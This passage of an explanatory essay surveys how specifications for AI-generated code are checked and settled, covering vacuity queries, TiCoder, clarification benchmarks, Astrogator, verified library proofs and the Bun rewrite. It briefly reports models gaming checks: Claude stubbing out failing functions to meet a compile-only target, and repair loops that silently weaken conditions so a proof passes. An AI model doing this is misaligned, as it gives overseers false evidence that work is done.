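One of the defective references, the contract for the minimum of an array, didn't require the minimum to be in the array. When the researchers added that condition, Verus proved 10 of the 11 generated contracts equivalent to the corrected reference. The eleventh failed only because the comparison included empty arrays, which the precondition excludes.

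A faulty reference can also hide a fault in the generated contract. If both have vacuous postconditions, which accept every output, they are equivalent. Verus proved 22 generated contracts equivalent to their references, although the vacuity queries or the input-output cases had flagged those contracts. In 17 of the 22 pairs, both the contract and the reference were vacuous. Running the vacuity queries on the references first would have exposed these 17.

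### What each check needs and misses

The checks suit different stages of a project, since a new one rarely has a reference specification but can always run the solver queries.

| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction queries | the specification and basic facts about the domain | rules that conflict in some situation | wrong rules that conflict with nothing |
| Vacuity queries | the specification | preconditions nothing satisfies, postconditions everything satisfies | weak conditions that still exclude something |
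| Comparing several versions | repeated translations and a solver | wording that the model reads in different ways | a mistake that all versions share |
| Back-translation compared by a solver | two further translations | meaning that changes between translations | omissions in the first translation |
| Back-translation compared with the requirement | one further translation and a careful reader | omissions and added conditions | details that the translator fills in or the reader overlooks |
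| LLM judge | the requirement and a model | about three quarters of faulty specifications in the test by Agarwal and colleagues | the other quarter, and it rejects some good ones |
| Comparison with a reference | a trusted reference and a verifier | differences in either direction, on all inputs | errors that the reference shares, and it flags some equivalent contracts |

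## What can only the user settle, and how can they be asked?

Contradiction queries, repeated translations, LLM judges and reference contracts all compare a specification with something already written or generated, so they cannot show whether it matches what the user has in mind. Lahiri therefore calls the user the only oracle for specifications, meaning that only the user can say which ones are right.

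The box office example shows why more checking would not change this. The request to remove duplicate ticket numbers could lead to a specification that keeps one copy of each number or one that drops every number that appears more than once. Both specifications are consistent and non-vacuous, and a model could write code that verifies against either. Test cases or a reference specification would distinguish them only if their author already knew which reading the box office wanted.

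*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes intent as the set of programs the user would accept, much as Wayne does. It points out that no procedure can test whether a program belongs to this set. The user knows what the program should do but may not be able to read code, so a tool has to present the choice in a form the user can judge.

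If the user skips this step, they still have to make the judgement later. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that a developer who starts from a loose prompt repeatedly "becomes the oracle", because they have to check the output after every correction. A test records the decision once and applies it the same way each time.

### Showing the user an example

TiCoder, a research system from 2022, has users judge concrete cases. A model generates several programs and several tests from the request. The system shows the user tests on which the programs behave differently, and the user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef" (presumably for inputs the program need not handle). It then runs the programs and discards those that conflict with the answers.

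In Lahiri's example, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. The user says yes to [2, 3] as the result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and no to [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Suppose the model had written these three programs:

| Program returns | [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| each shared value once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| as many copies as both lists contain | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
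| one copy for every matching pair | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 2, 2] |

The "yes" confirms the general idea but removes none of the three programs, and the "no" removes only the middle one. Lahiri naturally takes the "no" to mean that the user wants each value once, but the program that returns four 2s also remains. To remove it, the system would have to propose [2] and get a "yes", which would rule out every other output for that input. A "no" rules out only the output proposed.

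In the TiCoder team's own study, 15 professional developers worked on benchmark problems. They judged AI-generated code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The effect is large, but the study was early and small, and it used short, self-contained functions. It shows that people can judge examples well when a tool picks useful ones.

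Choosing questions is harder for larger programs. Lahiri notes that generating enough alternative programs becomes expensive for large blocks of code. The number of questions also grows. If a program involves 20 independent choices with two options each, a user would need to answer at least 20 yes-or-no questions to settle them all. Lahiri therefore wants tools to rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent.

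Like the comparison of several generated specifications, TiCoder finds nothing to ask about when all the versions share a misreading.

Some requirements are also hard to capture in an example. Councilman and colleagues consider a request to install numpy, a Python library. An obvious test is whether the command "import numpy" works, but it can succeed just because the current folder contains a file called numpy.py. A user who approved this test could end up with a program that installed nothing.

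### Asking questions in words

Like TiCoder, *ClarifyGPT* (2023) compares generated programs, but it replaces the yes-or-no test with a question. If the programs behave differently, the model identifies what is unclear and writes a question about it. In an evaluation with people, this raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 16.83% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 70%.

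*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the right questions without comparing programs. Two PhD students took 419 contest problems and deleted one to three details from each, such as how to break a tie, and changed nothing else. For each deletion, they recorded a question and its answer, taken from the deleted text. At each turn, the model had to ask one question or submit its code. If its question matched a recorded one, it received the recorded answer. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous.

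The table shows the share of problems each model solved when it had the full requirement, and when details were missing but it could ask questions. On average, a problem had 1.65 missing details.

| Model | Full requirement | Details missing, questions allowed | Questions asked per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
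| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |

Even when they could ask questions, the models lost between 7.8 and 19.8 percentage points, though they did better than when they coded directly from the incomplete text. When Fang and colleagues gave the models all the recorded questions and answers, scores came close to those for the full requirement. Most of the remaining loss therefore seems to come from questions that the models did not ask.

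When one detail was missing, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When two were missing, the best model asked about both 8% of the time. When three were missing, models asked about all three very rarely, if at all. Models asked about missing units and rounding rules fairly often, but about missing comparison rules, such as how to order items with equal scores, at most 12.5% of the time. Extra reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 48.8% to 50.0% on full requirements but lowered it from 38.2% to 34.3% when the model had to ask for missing details.

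The benchmark probably overstates the harm from missing information a little, because at least one deletion left the requirement clear. The problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but this follows from the two numbers, so there was nothing to ask. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text.

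### Users who are vague or change their minds

Recorded answers are always precise and never change. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user who could be more difficult, and tested newer models on 341 whole projects (games, small apps and websites). Each project starts with a request of about 13 tokens, roughly a short sentence. Only the simulated user can see the document behind it, which contains an average of 193 separate requirements. The model can ask questions for up to 20 rounds and must then write its own requirements document.

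Another model scores each hidden requirement as 1 if the new document covers it, 0 if the document omits it and -1 if the document contradicts it. The table shows the average scores for three kinds of user, which Chen and colleagues modelled on real conversations between developers and coding agents.

| Model | Precise user | Vague user | User who changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
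| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average of all six models | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Asking more questions did little to make up for vague answers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds with a precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague one, and only 8% of its questions to vague users clarified any hidden requirement. Users who changed their minds often revealed important information only after several rounds, so a model that stopped early would have missed it.

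GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents of the six models but had the lowest share of useful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share but wrote much weaker documents, averaging 0.36. Chen and colleagues conclude that besides asking useful questions, a model must understand the answers and combine them. Good guessing probably also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, since many of the 193 requirements of an ordinary website follow from convention. It may also have had an advantage because it played the user.

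Questions still improved every model's documents, and the better documents led to better code. But nobody could ask a user about 193 requirements one at a time, so a model has to guess most of them and ask only about the few that convention doesn't settle.

These two benchmarks make it possible to compare many models cheaply, but no person answers the questions, so the results can't show whether real users would understand the questions or still be paying attention in the fourteenth round.

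### A formal language that users can read

Councilman and colleagues take another approach, which is to show the user the specification itself in a notation close to English. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers from a central one called the controller. One of their examples is the request to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b. In their notation, its three possible readings would look roughly like this:

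```
copy file from remote "/path/a" to remote "/path/b"
copy file from controller "/path/a" to remote "/path/b"
copy file from remote "/path/a" to controller "/path/b"
```

The researchers meant the first. All six models they tried wrote code only for the second, so comparing the generated programs would not have revealed the ambiguity. A user who sees the word "controller" in the query could notice the mistake before any code runs.

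The notation leaves out details that users can't be expected to know. On Debian, a version of Linux, the package for numpy is called python3-numpy. If the query contained package names, a user might approve "numpy" and get a program that fails. The query therefore contains only "install numpy", and a database supplies the right name for each system.

A query also leaves some choices open. If the user asks for a copy of a git repository, one program may assume that git is already installed, while another installs it first. Both satisfy the query, but the first fails on a machine without git, and the second needs administrator rights that the user may not want to give. Astrogator can identify what a program has assumed or added, so the user can review a short list of these choices once the code exists and doesn't have to foresee them when approving the query.

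On 21 tasks, the verifier proved 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The chance that an approved program is correct also depends on how many of the generated programs are correct. If half are, and the verifier approves every incorrect program it fails to identify, about 91% of the approved programs will be correct. If only a quarter are, the figure drops to about 78%. In this test, the verifier approved any program that satisfied the query, and nobody reviewed the assumptions, so a careful user who did might catch some of the remaining errors.

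The experiment measured the verifier and did not test whether users notice a wrong query. The system does not yet translate requests into queries. Councilman and colleagues expect a language model to do this, and warn that a wrong query would produce a guarantee about the wrong thing. The approach suits narrow fields best, because someone has to build the vocabulary and database for each one.

### Reviewing decisions before the code exists

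GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (November 2026) describes a prototype tool for proof-driven development (PDD) in teams, developed with Microsoft Research. The tool reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a plain-language document called the intent artifact. Two reviewers must approve the plan. The tool then turns what it can into a Verus specification and proves that the agent's code meets it. Tests check the parts that a proof can't cover, such as a user interface or a third-party cryptography library.

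If the specification contradicts itself, the tool reports the conflict to the team, who decide how to resolve it. This avoids one danger of repair loops, in which a model resolves the conflict by weakening a condition without telling the team.

One of GitHub Next's examples of an intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." A natural translation is:

```
postcondition:  if the result is an admin token,
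                the account is an admin account
```

A program that never gives anyone an admin token satisfies both this postcondition and the sentence, which restricts who may have a token but doesn't require that anyone get one. The team almost certainly wants administrators to get their tokens, but perhaps not administrators whose accounts are suspended. A useful review would include questions about both cases.

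Team members approve the plain-language document, so people without training in formal methods can review it. However, errors can enter after approval, when the document is translated into Verus. PDD Kit also has a language model look for gaps, which should catch some of these errors, though LLM judges miss many faults.

### Why approval can be weak evidence

People can misread a specification even when they know the notation. The experts who rated the "common elements" postcondition as strong overlooked that an empty list always satisfies it. They would probably have noticed if someone had asked whether an empty list was an acceptable answer for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. A tool could use a solver to find such cases and show them next to the formula. Lahiri also suggests explaining formal properties in plain language, though a model's explanation may describe the intended property rather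 than the one the formula expresses.

Reviewers may also approve without reading. One reason GitHub Next gives for moving review away from code is that people skim huge changes from an agent. But reviewing a specification instead saves little reading when it is nearly as long as the code, as in VeriContest.

An approved specification may not make people better at reviewing code, either. InfoQ's *when spec driven development pays off* reports a study in which having an approved specification did not help reviewers catch more bugs in AI-generated code. In the TiCoder study, by contrast, developers did much better with TiCoder's help. One possible reason is that TiCoder asks about one case at a time, whereas a reviewer with a specification must work out which cases to consider.

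If most of the tests a tool proposes are right, a busy user may get into the habit of answering short questions with "Yes". TiCoder keeps approved tests to check later versions of the program, so after a careless "Yes" to a wrong test, those versions would be checked against the mistake. A tool could reduce this risk by asking the user to type the expected result for [7, 8, 8, 9]. That takes longer, but the user has to think about the repeated number.

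The hardest case is a user who has not yet decided. Tornhill's *A Blast from the Past* argues, as Brooker does, that people come to understand a problem partly by building something and watching what it does. The box office staff may have no policy on repeated ticket numbers until they see a list with one missing. They would answer if asked earlier, but they might change their minds on the first busy evening.

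### When the answer changes

A user who changes their mind also makes earlier answers out of date. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, describes an example with IBM's coding agent Bob, in which the design of a shopping-cart policy changed from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests. But the code and the tests had kept the old number:

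```
design:   90 days
code:     30 days
tests:    expect 30 days
```

The tests passed because they compared the code with the old decision. The links did not help because they record which test belongs to which requirement, and that had not changed. If the policy sets how long the shop keeps an abandoned cart, a test that looked for the cart on day 60 would have exposed the problem, because the old code has deleted the cart by then and the new design still keeps it.

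A formal proof would have the same weakness, because the old code would still verify against a postcondition that said 30 days.

*Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* proposes handling such changes by correcting the written prompt first and then the code. In Eisele's example, the design did change first, but nothing after it was updated with the new number. The rule therefore works only if someone also updates the tests and any formal specification. One safeguard would be to treat every test linked to a changed requirement as unapproved until a person reviews it again. For the shopping cart, someone who knew that the answer was now 90 days would then have seen the test that still used 30.

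This becomes harder as the number of documents grows. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes repositories that, after six months of work with agents, contain a second system of requirements, designs, plans and task lists beside the code, often out of date. Each file may hold its own copy of a decision. A change from 30 to 90 days then has to reach every copy, and an agent that reads an old one will build the old policy again.

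## For which software can a correct specification be obtained?

How long a shop keeps an abandoned cart is the shop's choice, and it may change. Much other software has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on what one user wants. For example, developers don't need to ask users whether a program should crash, and a program that reads network messages has to follow the same published format for everyone. A team that can take its specification from such a standard has less to guess and less to keep up to date.

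### Properties that almost every program should have

Specifying a general safety property takes almost no knowledge of what the program is for. For example, neither an image viewer nor a tax program should crash or access memory it isn't allowed to.

Anthropic and the company Theorem relied on this in their proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test feeds a library large amounts of generated data to see whether anything goes wrong, but it can only try some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into a statement about every input up to a fixed size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which Claude proved for 239 of the points where tests pass data to a library:

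```
for every input under 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    no memory-safety error and no failed assertion
```

The proofs cover compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor. Each program runs in a single thread, contains all its library code in one file and has a fixed amount of memory. The proofs rely on a model of how the processor and Linux behave. They don't cover a 65 MB input or a part of the library that the tests never reach.

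Within those bounds, the work was much more thorough than testing. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where a library needed a fix, the proof applies only to the fixed version.

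Satisfying the property is little evidence that a library does its job. An XML reader that skipped every second entry in a file and then exited normally would satisfy it, unless a programmer had written an assertion to catch the missing entries.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects verify the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result, and the same method works for programs written in many languages.

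### An existing program as the standard

When a team rewrites a program, it can answer most questions about what the new version should do by checking the old one. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a deliberately mechanical translation that changed as little behaviour as possible. In a trial on three files, two other instances of Claude checked that each new file behaved like the old one.

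The main check was Bun's own test suite, which contains about a million assertions. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged on both versions. Sumner had earlier set a weaker target, telling Claude to get all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, which are placeholders that do none of the work. The stubs compiled, but few would have returned the results the tests expected.

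The new version passed the tests on all six platforms by 14 May. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's summary that "barely anyone noticed". Willison also found a version of Bun that was not yet public in an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his summary is not an outside assessment. Claude Code probably doesn't use every feature of Bun, so a fault in the features it doesn't use could have gone unnoticed.

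A test suite covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Differential testing avoids this limit by running the old and new programs on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The old program provides the expected results, so nobody has to write them down. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. According to OpenNET, the researchers compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, roughly 850, were all known edge cases.

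Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same technique for checking a formal model of a program. If the model can run, a tester can compile it and compare it with the original. This is an easy way to find translation mistakes, such as an error case missing from the model, but it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

Differential testing also preserves old bugs. Suppose a converter has always used 1.6 kilometres to the mile. A new version that uses 1.609 is more accurate, but the comparison flags the difference as a fault. If the developers then change the new version to match the old one, they put the error back.

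Sumner wanted to keep Bun's behaviour but not its crashes. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after it had been freed, or from freeing it twice. The Rust compiler rejects such code in safe Rust. The port therefore used the old program as its specification for ordinary behaviour and Rust's general rules as its specification for memory. Some of the code still uses unsafe Rust, where the programmer has to ensure memory safety, and Sumner plans to reduce it gradually.

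Most programming changes an existing program. Lahiri points out that the intent then includes the current behaviour as well as the description of the change. If the request is to add caching, which stores results for reuse, the new version should usually return the same results as the old one, but faster. If the request is to fix a bug, the two versions should differ in exactly the cases where the old one was wrong, and somebody has to identify those cases.

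### Published formats

Standards bodies publish rules for network messages so that programs by different people can exchange them. A very simple format might be:

```
length:   one byte, at least 1
data:     exactly as many bytes as "length" gives
```

The message [3, 10, 20, 30] follows these rules, but [3, 10, 20] doesn't, because its first byte gives a length of three and only two bytes of data follow. A program that doesn't check for this might read a third byte from whatever comes next in memory and send it back to a stranger.

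3DGen is designed to prevent this kind of error. It turns such standards into verified, memory-safe parsers by having agents draft a version in the language 3D, which they refine with the help of tests generated by a tool. It has handled formats from DNS, which finds the address for a website's name, and QUIC, which carries web traffic.

A specification written in a restricted language can still be wrong, but its mistakes are easier to find. If the draft required a length of at least 2, the verified parser would reject the valid message [1, 10]. A reviewer could notice the error by comparing one line of the draft with one sentence of the standard, without reading any C.

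A standard can also supply the specification for existing code. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950.

A format defines what a message must look like but does much less to ensure that its contents are true. A DNS reply can follow every rule of the format and still give the address of a criminal's server.

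### Stable systems that many others depend on

No existing standard covered everything the developers of the seL4 kernel needed to specify, so they wrote their own specification. They then proved that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what it requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same effort per line of code, a program as long as Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years.

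That much work can be worthwhile for a kernel because every other program on the machine depends on it and its basic job changes slowly. A shop that revises its returns policy every spring would benefit little from a specification that took years to write.

LLMs have made proofs take much less work. Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. But before a prover can start, someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus illustrate this with a queue that several threads use at once. The property to prove could be that memory stays safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that a stalled thread can't hold up all the others. Someone must also decide whether the program can run out of memory and which operations other threads can't interrupt. According to Tolmach and Klaus, seL4 took years of expert work on the specification "before a single proof mattered".

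### Software whose purpose is still unsettled

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. A database hides a great deal of engineering behind a simple interface, and experts can define fairly exactly what it must do. A user interface has to satisfy guidelines, users' wishes and matters of taste rather than a mathematical formula. A team could still verify single properties of a user interface, such as that every button has a label, but not that customers will find the right button.

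Other software is hard to specify because of how it works. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events, or for a machine learning pipeline. Results so far come mostly from self-contained functions, whereas real programs share data, run several tasks at once and depend on other systems.

Business rules can be easy to write in logic but hard to settle on. A shop may specify "Delete an abandoned cart after 90 days" having chosen 90 without much thought, and may change it later. A correct specification is even harder to obtain for a new product, because there is no old version to compare it with and its users haven't tried it yet.

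Most products contain parts of several kinds. A ticket shop might get its specifications from these sources:

| Part of the ticket shop | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| Reading an uploaded file without crashing | general safety properties |
| The barcode on the ticket | the published standard for the barcode |
| Prices in a rewritten version | the old version, if its prices were right |
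| Repeated ticket numbers | a decision by the box office |
| The screen for choosing a seat | trials with customers |

Even the unsettled parts may have a few firm rules. In the ticket shop, one might be that no two valid tickets are ever for the same seat at the same show. Selling, refunding and exchanging tickets must all preserve this rule, whatever else changes. Lahiri calls such a rule for a whole module a class invariant and argues that one good invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. The box office staff could confirm the rule without knowing how any of the functions work.

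### What a proof leaves open to attackers

Attackers look for cases that a specification omits, including ones that ordinary users may never run into. They can also choose inputs that break a proof's assumptions. According to OpenNET, the proofs on the 123 libraries leave out threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program runs) and abnormal hardware behaviour, among other things. The table adds the limit on input size and the meaning of the output, with a possible attack for each.

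| Outside the proof | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|
| Inputs of 64 MB or more | sending a larger file |
| Several threads | timing two requests so that they interfere |
| Dynamic linking | using a flaw in the shared code |
| Abnormal hardware behaviour | causing errors in a memory chip |
| Whether the output is right | finding a request that returns someone else's data |

The last of these gaps is the hardest to close with general properties. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. For example, a shop's website might show any order to anyone who types in its number. Nothing crashes and the program uses its memory correctly, so a proof like the one for the libraries would succeed. To prove that the bug is absent, someone must first write down that customers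 may see only their own orders.

Logic bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding these bugs with LLMs, and the simplest worked best. Such a search can help a team find a rule it forgot to specify.

The verified Lean version of zlib had a different kind of gap: a missing specification left it open to a denial-of-service attack. Specifications of outputs often don't cover time or memory, and an attacker who can exhaust either may stop a program even if its outputs are always correct.

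What the proof relies on may also contain mistakes. Keles points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking, and that seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, had bugs despite extensive peer review.

Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". When proofs took years, a reader could assume that researchers had chosen meaningful properties, because their reputations depended on that choice. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can review with the same care. A user who knows only that a library is verified can't tell whether it was proved to give correct results or merely not to crash.

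### How much formality to demand

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. Kleppmann argues that proofs suit language models well because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to code written by hand. Eleven months later, Keles judged that the prediction had come true.

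Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* also concludes that if AI lets verification scale, security may come to depend more on proving that vulnerabilities are absent and less on racing to patch them. Galois sells formal verification, so it would benefit from this change.

Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it. This argument doesn't extend to specifications. If a model writes that the shop may show any order to anyone, the checker can't detect the mistake.

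Tolmach and Klaus therefore think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, also sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe they still need experts. But the benchmarks in which models wrote faulty specifications support the same view, as do the repair loops that produced a proof by dropping most of the requirement.

Tolmach and Klaus still see a use for formal models that nobody has reviewed. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The work led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. A developer can confirm each bug in the program itself, so it doesn't matter much if the formal model is wrong elsewhere. However, a single mistake in the model could invalidate a proof that no bugs remain.

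Lahiri proposes matching the effort to the reliability a program needs, from a few tests of ambiguous cases to full proofs of the critical parts. The tests can also expose a faulty postcondition before anyone tries to prove that code meets it. But a few well-chosen tests leave many inputs unchecked, so they offer little protection against an attacker looking for those inputs.

The right level also depends on how settled the requirement is. In the ticket shop, the code that reads uploaded files is a good candidate for a proof, because anyone can send it a malicious file and the requirement that it not crash won't change. For repeated ticket numbers, a test is a better start, because the box office staff can read it and the expected result is easy to change if they change their minds.
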